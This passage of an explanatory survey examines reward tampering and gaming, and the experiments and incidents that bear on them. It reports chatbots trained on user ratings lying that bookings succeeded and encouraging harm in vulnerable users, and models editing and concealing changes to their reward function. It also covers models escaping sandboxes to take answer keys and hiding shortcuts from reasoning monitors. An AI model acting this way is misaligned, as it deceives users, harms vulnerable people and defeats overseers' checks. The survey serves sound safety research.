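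On any single step, the action taken has no effect on which action the supervisor rates, but over training the two are correlated because both follow the learner's changing preferences. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by making each update larger in proportion to how rarely the learner asks about that action. In the two-action problem, decoupled Q-learning preferred the right action more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs with the correction, but in only 15 without it. In Unlock Door, leaving out the correction raised tampering from 12% to 19%.

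### When the corruption does not cancel

The proof assumes that the corruption is the same whichever action the supervisor is rating, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings. The assumption fails for *self-aggrandizing* actions, which specifically raise their own ratings. For example, an assistant that puts its user in a good mood may raise all its ratings equally, but one that persuades its user that persuasion is good raises the rating of persuasion in particular.

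In a variant of the example, pushing adds 10 only to ratings of pushing. If the learner pushes with probability q, a question about pushing returns an average rating of 10q, while a question about work returns 1. Training therefore favours pushing whenever q is above 0.1. A learner that starts by pushing half the time will end up always pushing, but one that starts at 5% will push less and less. Without decoupling, pushing earns 10 every time the learner tries it, so training favours it from any starting point. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling can still help when such actions are rare enough. The example supports this, but they did not prove a general result.

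Other kinds of corruption weaken the signal without reversing it. If the training algorithm limits ratings to between 0 and 1, both actions receive a rating of 1 whenever the learner pushes, and the average update in the original example falls from 0.25 to 0.125. If corruption replaced every rating with the same constant, the learner would have nothing to learn from, so no method can succeed against every possible corruption.

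The five-step argument against perfect isolation still applies to the action being rated, because the supervisor has to receive some description of it. This hardly matters for a short list of movements in a simulated room, but it matters more for a long piece of persuasive text, because reading the text to rate it exposes the supervisor to the persuasion even if the learner never sends it to anyone else.

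The method also needs accurate approval, which requires the supervisor to foresee where an action will lead. Decoupling makes this harder because the supervisor never sees what happens after the action they rate. In the experiments, a trained network supplied the ratings. A person giving one rating per second would need more than three years of nonstop work to rate 100 million actions. The number of ratings can probably be much smaller, since Uesato and colleagues point to other approval-based systems that learned Atari Bowling and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback.

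Even with perfect ratings, a learner with no incentive to disturb something may still disturb it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, treat decoupled approval as one of a family of methods that remove such incentives. They argue that these methods are safe only if the thing is *stable*, meaning that a learner with no reason to influence it is unlikely to do harm by accident. In their simulation of an article recommender, users become more interested in whatever they see, and their preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random. REALab's blocks are fairly stable by comparison, since the learner with secure reward seriously disturbed them in only 6% of episodes.

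### Later tests

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the Unlock Door results. Kumar and colleagues built REALab on one of DeepMind's internal simulators, so anyone outside the company would probably have to build their own version. But later researchers have tested related methods, and their results are relevant to the two main assumptions.

In their work on MONA, Farquhar and colleagues tried a rating method that they describe as conceptually related to decoupled approval. A language model first summarized a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decided whether to grant the loan using only the summary. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, so a summary that secretly conveyed it would earn more reward. They rated each summary by giving it to a frozen model, one that was no longer learning,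 and scoring that model's decision. The model being trained began to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on that signal.

This shows what happens when an output can influence its own rating, although it did not test decoupled approval itself, in which the supervisor judges an action without seeing its results. The summary being evaluated directly influenced the model whose decision determined its score, and drawing a separate summary for evaluation would not have prevented this. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its real consequences.

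*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests what happens when approval ratings are imperfect. In this small grid world, the learner should push one box into a hole, but it can cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two. The original MONA data show cheating in 91.5% of episodes with ordinary reinforcement learning and in none with exact approval. Heath replaced the exact approval with predictions from trained classifiers. The best learner trained this way never cheated, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with exact approval.

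Heath attributes the poor performance to too little training, which is plausible, since this learner had 1,536 steps and the original ones had about a million. The absence of cheating is also weak evidence, because a learner that seldom gets even one box into the hole has had little chance to find out that two are worth more.

### Putting the blocks out of reach

Kumar and colleagues note that REALab also lets the simulator's designer isolate the blocks by putting them somewhere inaccessible. Alternatively, the designer can have the reward program compare several sets of blocks for signs of interference.

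In several experiments, the blocks were so far from the apples that the learners never discovered they could tamper, so the researchers adjusted the positions to make tampering easier to find. The standard learner's 78% therefore partly depends on where the blocks were placed. It is good evidence that learners trained in the ordinary way will exploit a tampering opportunity once they find one, but weak evidence of how often they would find one in a room designed to prevent that.

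Kumar and colleagues expect isolation to be harder with human supervisors. In REALab, a learner can collect every apple without learning that the blocks move. But a personal assistant has to learn how its user reacts to different suggestions to be useful, and that knowledge would also help it influence the user's ratings. It will also try out some of that influence in its normal work, for example by recommending political articles, some of which will be polarising. Kumar and colleagues therefore treat REALab as an easier test than the real world. They would be very wary of deploying a method that tampers there, but they accept that a method that passes may still fail with human supervisors.

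## Users and raters who can be influenced

The designer of a REALab room can put the blocks out of the learner's reach, but raters have to read a system's answers to rate them. A sandbox can keep a language model off the internet and out of the database that stores the ratings, but it has to let the answers through. It can't remove only the parts that sway the rater, because the same sentence may also inform them. The operator in the sealed room was open to influence in this way, as is anyone who presses a thumbs-up button under a chatbot's reply.

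Kumar and colleagues apply their model of corrupt feedback to a personal assistant. The true reward is the user's satisfaction according to the idealised preferences they had before any manipulation. The corruption is the gap between those preferences and the ones the user reports, which depends on their state of mind and what they have been told. Unlike in REALab, nobody can measure this gap directly, because the user's reports are the main evidence of their preferences.

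### Four ways to a better rating

An assistant that comments on business plans and learns from its users' ratings could raise those ratings in at least four ways without improving its comments.

| What raises the rating | Example | Gaming or tampering? |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the rater what they want | Praising a weak plan because its author enjoys praise | Gaming, since the rater is the same as before |
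| Misleading the rater about what was done | Claiming to have checked figures that it never opened | Tampering with the information behind the rating |
| Changing what the rater wants | Convincing the author, over months, that plans don't need figures | Disputed |
| Reaching the rater through other people | Convincing the author's business partner, who then convinces the author | Tampering by a longer route, if the direct version would count |

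Telling people what they want to hear is called *sycophancy*. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats it as a way of exploiting a flaw in the reward. Developers usually train a *reward model* to predict human ratings and use its predictions as the reward. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns this preference and training then amplifies it. The survey adds that larger models are more sycophantic because they are better at inferring what a user believes.

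Whether changing a user's preferences counts as reward tampering is disputed, and the answer depends on what counts as the reward function. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, point out that a news recommender's reward function is a fixed rule that turns clicks into points. They treat the user as part of the environment, so they call changing the user's interests "transition tampering", meaning that the recommender tampers with how the environment responds, not with the reward. But if the reward process includes people, as the can robot's included the office manager, changing the user's interests to get more clicks is reward tampering.

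This is partly a dispute about words, but it affects which remedies are available. Kasirzadeh and Evans show that several proposed remedies for reward tampering assume that the user's hidden preferences have no effect on the next state the learner observes. A recommender can't meet this condition because the clicks it observes depend on the user's preferences.

Deciding which kinds of influence to forbid is a harder problem. An assistant that explains to a user why their plan needs a cash-flow forecast also changes what the user wants, and may get better ratings afterwards. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, accept that people's preferences should be free to change in response to good arguments and evidence. They therefore want learners to have no incentive to change preferences, rather than an incentive to preserve them.

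### A recommender with three actions

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a simulated recommender that offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time. It can only choose whether each article comes from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Each click earns one point. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. The simulation also includes a simple form of polarisation, inspired by research on social media, in which articles from the opposing side make users more likely to click on articles from their own, up to a maximum chance of 75%.

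After training on five types of user, a Q-learner ran for 10,000 episodes with each. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the episode learning what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked on. In the second half it recommended left-wing articles to the users, who had become more left-wing. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not use this strategy with centrist users, because its recommendations had no useful effect on them. The same pattern appeared with types of user that were absent from training.

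Influencing the user can increase total clicks even if it reduces them at first. Thirty left-wing articles in a row would get an average of 12 clicks from the strong left user if nothing changed. Suppose instead that eight right-wing articles are enough to push the user to the 75% cap. Those eight would average 0.8 clicks and the remaining 22 would average 16.5, for a total of 17.3. A recommender that counted only the next click would never choose this sequence, because the first eight articles get fewer clicks.

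The gain in the actual simulation was less impressive. A crude alternative that recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with the most-clicked source earned about as much. Yet the Q-learner settled on polarising its users each time the researchers retrained it. The experiment shows that limiting a system to very few actions does not prevent this kind of influence, provided that users respond as the simulation assumes. The experiment can't establish whether they do, and Kasirzadeh and Evans describe their simulation as highly abstracted.

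### Changing who the users are

A recommender can also improve its score by losing users whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service in which users become more interested in whatever topic the system puts at the top, and use the service more or less depending on how much the top article interests them. The system is a small neural network trained to predict the user's next click. Its predictions improve if it learns more about its users, but also if the unpredictable ones leave.

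Training on one click at a time doesn't reward the network for driving users away. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to do so *hidden*, meaning that it is present but the learning method doesn't respond to it. They then added *population-based training*, a common technique for tuning learners, which trained twenty networks in parallel and replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth every ten steps. The scoring rule stayed the same, but this outer loop could favour networks whose earlier recommendations had left them with easier users.

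Over 20 trials, both the mix of users and their interests changed faster with the outer loop than without it. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. The difference in speed appeared only among networks with more than 60% accuracy, which suggests that a learner must be fairly good at its task before it benefits. As in the other simulation, the researchers built in the possibility of shifting users, so the finding concerns only how fast the shift happened.

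In one experiment, learners played a game with two moves. Cooperating lowers a learner's current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point, so a learner that counts only the current reward should never cooperate. Ordinary policy-gradient learners almost never did, but many did when population-based training was used to select among them. A Q-learner without any outer loop also cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs, because its current move was correlated with its previous one. A training rule with a short horizon therefore does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

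Companies also have outer loops. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how Meta developed chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions. The reinforcement learning optimised one reply at a time, but Meta also compared versions by how much people used them over a week. That comparison could in principle favour a version that changes its users or drives some away. Nothing in the paper indicates that this happened, and comparing 15 versions involves far less selection than comparing 20 networks every ten steps.

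### Language models and simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained model, and had other language models play the users. The conversations lasted one or two turns and began from 128,000 different prompts.

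In one setting, the user asked for help booking a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Admitting the error tended to get a thumbs-down. The trained model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to raise doubts about whether the user should travel at all. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings later if they tried it and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks. With users who already wanted to do something harmful, or who held extreme political views, it learned to encourage and agree with them. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training, and larger models from another family, Gemma-2, developed them too.

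In a further experiment using simulated therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the background information on these users suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the prompts distinguished these users in some other way, without stating that they were gullible.

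Even if only 2% of users are vulnerable, a model that can tell them apart from the rest can learn to give them harmful replies. Suppose a harmful reply earns +1 from a vulnerable user and −1 from anyone else, while a sensible reply earns 0. If the model gave everyone the same reply, the harmful one would average 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, and training would remove it. But if the model gives it only to vulnerable users, the harmful reply earns +1 every time. A smaller vulnerable group provides fewer examples, so learning may take longer, but the harmful reply still earns the most from that group.

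Two remedies only partly worked. Adding standard safety data, up to three quarters of the training mix, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training helped more. In the booking task, the model stopped lying that bookings had succeeded but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to spot. Tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and showed none when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

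A short horizon would not have helped here, since most of these replies earned their reward within a turn or two. The recommender had to give up early clicks to polarise its users, but a flattering or false answer can earn reward immediately.

### Ratings from real users

Evidence from real users is milder. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot partly on a prediction of whether a reply would receive a heart emoji. The prediction had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and they tested each version on at least a million live prompts. Hearts rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3. Since about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, the larger increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies.

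The replies became more cheerful and more often included a goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often react at the end of a pleasant conversation. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.0% in the moderate version and 2.8% in the most heavily trained one, which sometimes repeated it turn after turn to people who hadn't finished. The most heavily trained version's average helpfulness score fell by 16%, compared with 4% for the moderate version. This is gaming, and nothing in the results suggests that users came to want more goodbyes.

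CharacterFlywheel reports similar problems with thumbs-up data. Users seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, and often gave one to closing pleasantries. The developers decided against using these ratings directly as a reward in reinforcement learning, and used them only to help rank candidate replies. They also saw over-optimisation in their twelfth version. The reward model trained on user conversations preferred that version to its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but people who used the characters used them 2.9% less. The developers now aim to keep this preference rate below 65%.

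In spring 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. The company believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

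OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company released it because the trial users seemed to like it. The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and said it planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

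OpenAI called this an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and the company did not say how much each one contributed to the sycophancy, so the new signal is a plausible but unproven cause. The user trial's failure is easier to explain, because the trial relied partly on the same kind of rating used in training. A model that had learned to please raters was likely to do well in it, which limited the trial's value as a second check.

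An AI system that pleases its users can also change them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants received either sycophantic or less agreeable replies about a conflict with another person. On the study's rating scales, those who got sycophantic replies were 1.08 points more convinced that they were right and 0.53 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies 0.38 points higher and trusted the system more. The same reply can therefore earn a better rating and change the person who gives the next rating. The study measured what participants intended to do, but not how they rated later replies.

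Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such effects in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions received a thumbs-up more often than average. This correlation may partly reflect which people choose to rate their conversations, but it is the pattern that would make training on those ratings risky.

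### Influence through a colleague

The rater can be someone other than the person who read the original answer. Suppose Ana and Ben work in the same office, and Ben's job includes rating an assistant's summaries from 0 to 1.

1. The assistant summarises a report for Ana and adds that automated summaries rarely contain mistakes.
2. There is a 50% chance that Ana believes this.
3. If she does, there is a 10% chance that she mentions it to Ben.
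4. If she mentions it, there is a 20% chance that Ben stops checking summaries against the originals. His ratings then rise by 0.1 on average.

The chance that the remark affects Ben's ratings is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1%, and the average increase is 0.001 per rating. If Ben had read the remark himself and responded to it in the same way, the average increase would have been 0.02, 20 times as much. Influence usually weakens like this because each step can fail, and because Ben also hears from people who disagree with Ana. It can grow if someone along the way has a large audience, for instance if Ana writes the office newsletter.

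The first steps are realistic, since Sharma and colleagues found that people asked Claude for the exact wording of personal messages, sent them, and came back for the next one. Some later regretted it and felt the messages hadn't really come from them.

If a million people in Ana's position read the same remark, and each knows a different rater in Ben's position, about 10,000 raters stop checking. The ratings then overstate the quality of the summaries, whether or not any training method favours the remark. Training can reinforce the remark only if something links it to the higher ratings Ben gives as a result. There is no such link when each answer is judged only by its own rating, because Ben is rating other summaries. A company could create one by comparing whole versions of its assistant by their average ratings, but the link would be weak if Ben's office uses both versions, since his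 lower standards would benefit both.

A barrier between the assistant and Ben would not stop the message from reaching him, because Ana passes it on. An office could stop it by keeping Ana and Ben apart until Ben has finished rating, but few offices could work that way.

### How easily people change

The simulations probably exaggerate how easily people change. Their users follow fixed formulas or come from a small language model, and a learner can practise on them thousands of times under the same conditions. Real people have friends and other sources of news, and they can be slow to change their minds. In field experiments around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months and found no significant change in political polarisation. Other field studies of recommenders have often found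 small effects on opinion.

These results count against the idea that recommenders routinely reshape their users' politics. They are weaker evidence about reward tampering, which requires only a change in what people click on or approve of. They are also averages, which could hide a strong effect on 2% of users. Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful replies, and OpenAI's experience makes that plausible. None of the studies of real users discussed here establishes whether a deployed system has learned to seek out such users.

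### Shorter answers, fewer choices, different raters

Designers can restrict what the rater sees, for example by keeping answers short. This leaves less room for an elaborate argument, but short answers can still flatter. Replies from the characters in CharacterFlywheel averaged only about 50 to 65 tokens (words or parts of words), and the developers still had to guard against flattery. In the heart-emoji experiment, hearts rose by 28% while reply length changed by no more than 2%. Short answers also leave out the reasoning that a careful rater would want to check.

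Multiple-choice answers are much more restrictive. A system that can only answer A, B, C or D conveys two bits per answer and cannot write its own arguments, but it can still pick the answer that the rater already believes. The protection also depends on what the options stand for. The political recommender had only three options, but each delivered an article written by someone else, which could still influence the user. The restriction works best when the options themselves are unlikely to persuade anyone and a program can check the answer before anyone reads it. Most of the work people want from a language model doesn't meet these conditions.

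Changing raters regularly gives a learner less to gain from influencing any one of them. Krueger and colleagues tested a close equivalent, *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner inherits whatever it has changed. In their simple tests, this brought the unwanted behaviour down to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although cooperation still reached 20% in one set-up with ten learners. It did not work well in the news recommender, possibly because every recommendation there shifts the user's interests, so each learner keeps inheriting users whom the others have already changed. The method also assumes that the copies don't affect one another, which isn't true of raters who talk to each other.

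Anonymous raters offer another protection. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can't tailor the answer to that person's weaknesses. It can still learn what works on annotators in general, such as a confident tone. Neither precaution is fully available with user feedback, because the person rating the answer also asked the question, and has often just described their situation in several paragraphs.

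## Language models trained by reinforcement in sandboxes

Developers let programs score a language model's work wherever the task allows it, as with code and mathematics, because flattery doesn't work on a program that runs tests. This removes the human rater from the reward process and leaves only software, some of which has to handle whatever the model produces.

### How a program scores a model's work

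Suppose a developer wants to train a model to fix bugs.

1. The model receives a description of a bug and the use of a *container*, a walled-off software environment with its own files and tools.
2. It issues commands, reads the results, edits files and eventually stops.
3. A scoring program runs tests on the edited code. The reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails.
4. The training algorithm makes the outputs from successful attempts more likely.

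No sandbox can keep the model's output away from step 3, because the tests must run the model's code. If the test files are in the container, the model may be able to edit them. If they are stored elsewhere, they still run the model's code, often with tools the model could have changed.

*SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, an update from interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, describes a stricter arrangement in which the model has to speed up an algorithm but cannot edit the file that contains the timing script. This blocks the most obvious way to tamper with the reward. But the script has to run the submitted program to time it, and the researchers still use a second model to check how often the first one cheats.

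Some training algorithms reinforce cheating most strongly on hard tasks. In *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm weights each attempt by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight passes by editing the tests. If the other seven fail, the average is 0.125, the standard deviation is 0.33, and the cheating attempt gets a weight of about 2.6. If three of the others pass honestly, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the weight is only 1. GRPO therefore reinforces cheating most on tasks the model can't yet do honestly, and a developer has to include such tasks for the model to improve.

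### A reward function within reach

*Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), by a team at Anthropic led by Carson Denison, gave the first known demonstration that a language model can go from milder cheating to editing its own reward function. The team used a curriculum of training environments in which cheating earned reward and became more serious at each stage. At the start, the model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. Later, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked finished. The last environment gave it a version of its own training code, including a file that computed its reward. The researchers never trained the model there, so any tampering had to carry over from the earlier stages. They did tell the model that it was in training, and they gave it a scratchpad it could treat as private.

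The model altered the reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of those trials, it also hid the change. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

Training away the model's sycophancy substantially reduced tampering but did not eliminate it. Adding standard harmlessness training made no significant difference.

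Readers who went through the published transcripts objected that many were harmless. The reward file contained a single function that returned −10 whatever the input, which would make learning impossible. The user had asked only how many training episodes had run. In many transcripts the model noticed the odd function, concluded that it was broken, tried to repair it and told the user. One critic added that the file could not have been part of any working training system, so the model was editing a file that was a reward in name only. A second reader classified 25 of the transcripts in which the edit had raised the reward. That reader judged that 14 seemed to involve a bad motive, and that in six the model was fairly clearly malign and hid the change from the user.

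The researchers conceded that they had cut too much of their discussion of the model's reasoning and that the set-up looked like a trick question. They added a passage saying that some transcripts looked malicious, some benign and some merely confused. They still objected to the well-meant edits, because the model had been asked for a number and had rewritten its reward function, and sometimes the test that protected it.

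The count of 45 is therefore probably two to four times too high as an estimate of how often the model schemed for reward. The motive matters much less for what training would do next, because a policy gradient would strengthen a confused repair as much as a deliberate fraud that earned the same reward. In a training run with a million episodes like this one, a rate of one in 730 would produce about 1,400 examples to reinforce, and a quarter of that rate would still produce about 340.

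The experiment is much weaker evidence about barriers, because the researchers deliberately put the reward file inside the sandbox, where few developers would leave one that was in actual use.

### Training on environments with loopholes

However, developers do leave loopholes by accident. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's production training environments that they knew were exploitable. They consider this a plausible stand-in for an ordinary training run at a company that had not worked hard to prevent such exploits.

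The model learned to exploit the training environments. In later simulated security evaluations, it broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It would also tamper with its own reward function. The version the researchers started with never made an unauthorised attack, so the extra training changed the model's behaviour. Because the researchers chose the environments for their loopholes, the experiment doesn't show how often a normal training run would have the same result.

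The trained model appeared well behaved where there was no clear grader, and Qi and colleagues found no signs that it sought reward beyond the current episode. The sealed room was built around the same short horizon, which gave little protection here because the simulations put the answer key, and in one case the grader, within the model's reach during the episode.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts a well-known set of grid-world puzzles from 2017 into text. In one puzzle, Tomato Watering, the agent's task is to water tomato plants, but a bucket on the grid lets it tamper with its reward by making every plant look watered. This raises the observed reward without watering the plants. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.3 and a true reward of 3.4, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, averaged 5.0 on both.

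That gap may mean less than it appears to. The models had no training on the task, and their instructions left out both the goal and the reward rule, so GPT-5-mini may have lacked information about what the bucket did. A model can also score well by accident, as another Qwen model did in a puzzle about accepting shutdown when it misidentified the shutdown tile as something to collect and walked into it.

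Çağatan and Zhao trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, using only puzzles that offered no way to tamper with the reward. In Boat Race, the learner should complete laps, but the reward comes from crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The trained models stepped back and forth over one tile. At the two largest sizes, this produced an observed reward of about 22 and a true reward near zero. A much larger model that completed real laps without any training got an observed reward of 24, so stepping back and forth produced almost as much observed reward as the intended behaviour.

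This is gaming, but how the models learned it is also relevant to tampering. Unlike a learner that starts from random movements, a language model already knows what a reward file or a test suite is, so it is far more likely to discover a way to tamper. However, the models in these puzzles stopped exploring once they found a strategy that earned reward. In a second puzzle, instructions to explore only delayed this. For the same reason, a model that has found an easy loophole might never find a harder route to the reward process.

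### Shortcuts that disappear from the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of cheating. If a model writes that it will edit the tests, a monitor can catch it. Developers may be tempted to penalise such statements during training as well.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google's penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

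Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more details from Google's safety report about this small run, which was not part of any production model. Solution features associated with cheating became 26% more common during training. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, including 11 that the reasoning did not mention, there were 126 at the end, including about 46 that it did not mention. In a comparable run where the penalty could not see the reasoning, talk of cheating stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably made the model less likely to mention its shortcuts, though the evidence for this effect comes from only one small run.

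The REALab detector failed in a similar way, when a learner trained against it found kinds of tampering that the detector didn't recognise. Google's case is worse in one respect, because the penalty also damaged a source of evidence for developers.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is reassuring if evaluators measured cheating by inspecting the finished work, but if they searched the models' reasoning for admissions, some of the cheating may have continued without appearing in the reasoning.

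### When models get out of the sandbox

In 2026 several laboratories disclosed that, during security tests, models had reached systems that were supposed to be off limits. One case was OpenAI's in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers.

None of this is reward tampering in itself, because a model can leave its sandbox without touching whatever produces its reward. It can also tamper with its reward without leaving the sandbox. The table shows the four combinations for a model that has to write a program that passes a test.

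| | Leaves the scoring alone | Changes the scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the sandbox | Writes a program that only prints the answers the test expects | Edits the test |
| Gets out of the sandbox | Copies the answers from another computer | Changes a score stored on another computer |

Only the right-hand column lists tampering. Copying an answer key is closer to gaming, since the scoring program works as designed and correctly reports a match. The four Anthropic incidents also happened during evaluations, where a high score doesn't necessarily feed back into training.

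One interpretation of the incidents is that the barriers failed because somebody made a mistake that others can avoid. This fits the Anthropic cases well. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet while the instructions described a simulation with no connection. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so there was no network barrier to fail.

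On the second reading, the failures are what the argument against perfect isolation predicts. The OpenAI case fits this reading somewhat better. *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026) reports that the models had limited network access so that they could install software, and that neither OpenAI nor the supplier knew about the flaw that let them get further. The work required some network access, and nobody could have put an unknown flaw on a list of things to check.

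The argument rules out only a guarantee of zero influence. It doesn't predict that a commercial sandbox will fail at a particular time, and a better-designed one might have contained the model. A researcher whom Gold interviewed suggested sending engineers to plug directly into the machines in a data centre instead of running risky tests over a network. That would probably make escape much harder, but the model's submissions would still reach the scoring program.

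Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Fixing the connection removes an opportunity but does not address the models' reasoning or their willingness to do harm.

### Do trained systems pursue reward?

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that training a system with rewards doesn't necessarily make it try to get more of them, although much of the worry about tampering assumes it does. Training uses reward to change the system's parameters, and the system need not represent reward or care about it. Training the can robot on its count of cans strengthens whatever computations led it to cans, so the result may be a robot that goes after cans. Such a robot could know that waving its gripper through the beam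 would raise the count and still have no interest in doing it.

A system that predicted how tampering would change its goals might have a reason not to tamper. Similarly, many people who have never taken a very addictive drug avoid it because they predict that it would feel good and make them want more.

Michael Cohen, whose sealed room appeared earlier, replied that the system's deeper motives make little difference. He argued that a sufficiently advanced system will form hypotheses about how its surroundings work, including how its rewards come about. If it then refines its idea of success according to the rewards it observes, and pursues success, it is optimising reward, whatever its ultimate reason. Similarly, he said, we can be fairly sure that Edward Snowden would be arrested if he tried to walk into the White House, even without knowing why he went.

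The reply works for any system that treats observed reward as its measure of success. Turner asks whether training produces such systems, and the reply largely assumes that it does. The question is partly empirical, and there is now some evidence on it.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They further trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and the company's leadership preferred another. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. The *grader gap* is the difference between how often the two copies use a given style. If the copy that believes the grader prefers the style uses it in 80% of its programs and the other copy uses it in 30%, the gap is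 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

They applied this to successive stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during the run, while preferences among the other authorities stayed near zero. In one test, a late version's honesty also depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. As a check, they measured an open model that other researchers had trained to exploit its rewards. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

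In one simple example, a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model worked this out and answered 4.

These results count against a strong form of Turner's view, on which reward shapes a system and the system ignores it, but they don't refute the more careful claim that reward-seeking is one of several possible products of training. The gap was smaller early in the run, so it depends on the training. Højmark and colleagues also leave open whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. *Why do models task game*, a study of cheating on coding tasks, raises the possibility that some cheating comes from a general tendency to bluff rather than from reward-seeking, since the same models can be overconfident about software tools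 that don't exist.

If Turner is right about a given system, a barrier mostly has to prevent accidental tampering during training, because an accident that increases reward will be reinforced. The learning method still creates an incentive to tamper, but that incentive has no effect until tampering first succeeds. If Cohen is right, the system may look for an opening it has never used, and the barrier has to withstand a deliberate search by a system that understands how its reward is produced.

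Even if Turner is right, a capable system might still tamper with its reward process. His essay quotes a fellow researcher, Quintin Pope, who remarked that an AI would probably want control of its reward button to stop anyone from using the button to change its values. Such a system would tamper to protect its goals, even if doing so earned it no extra reward.

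## Learning methods that remove the gain from tampering

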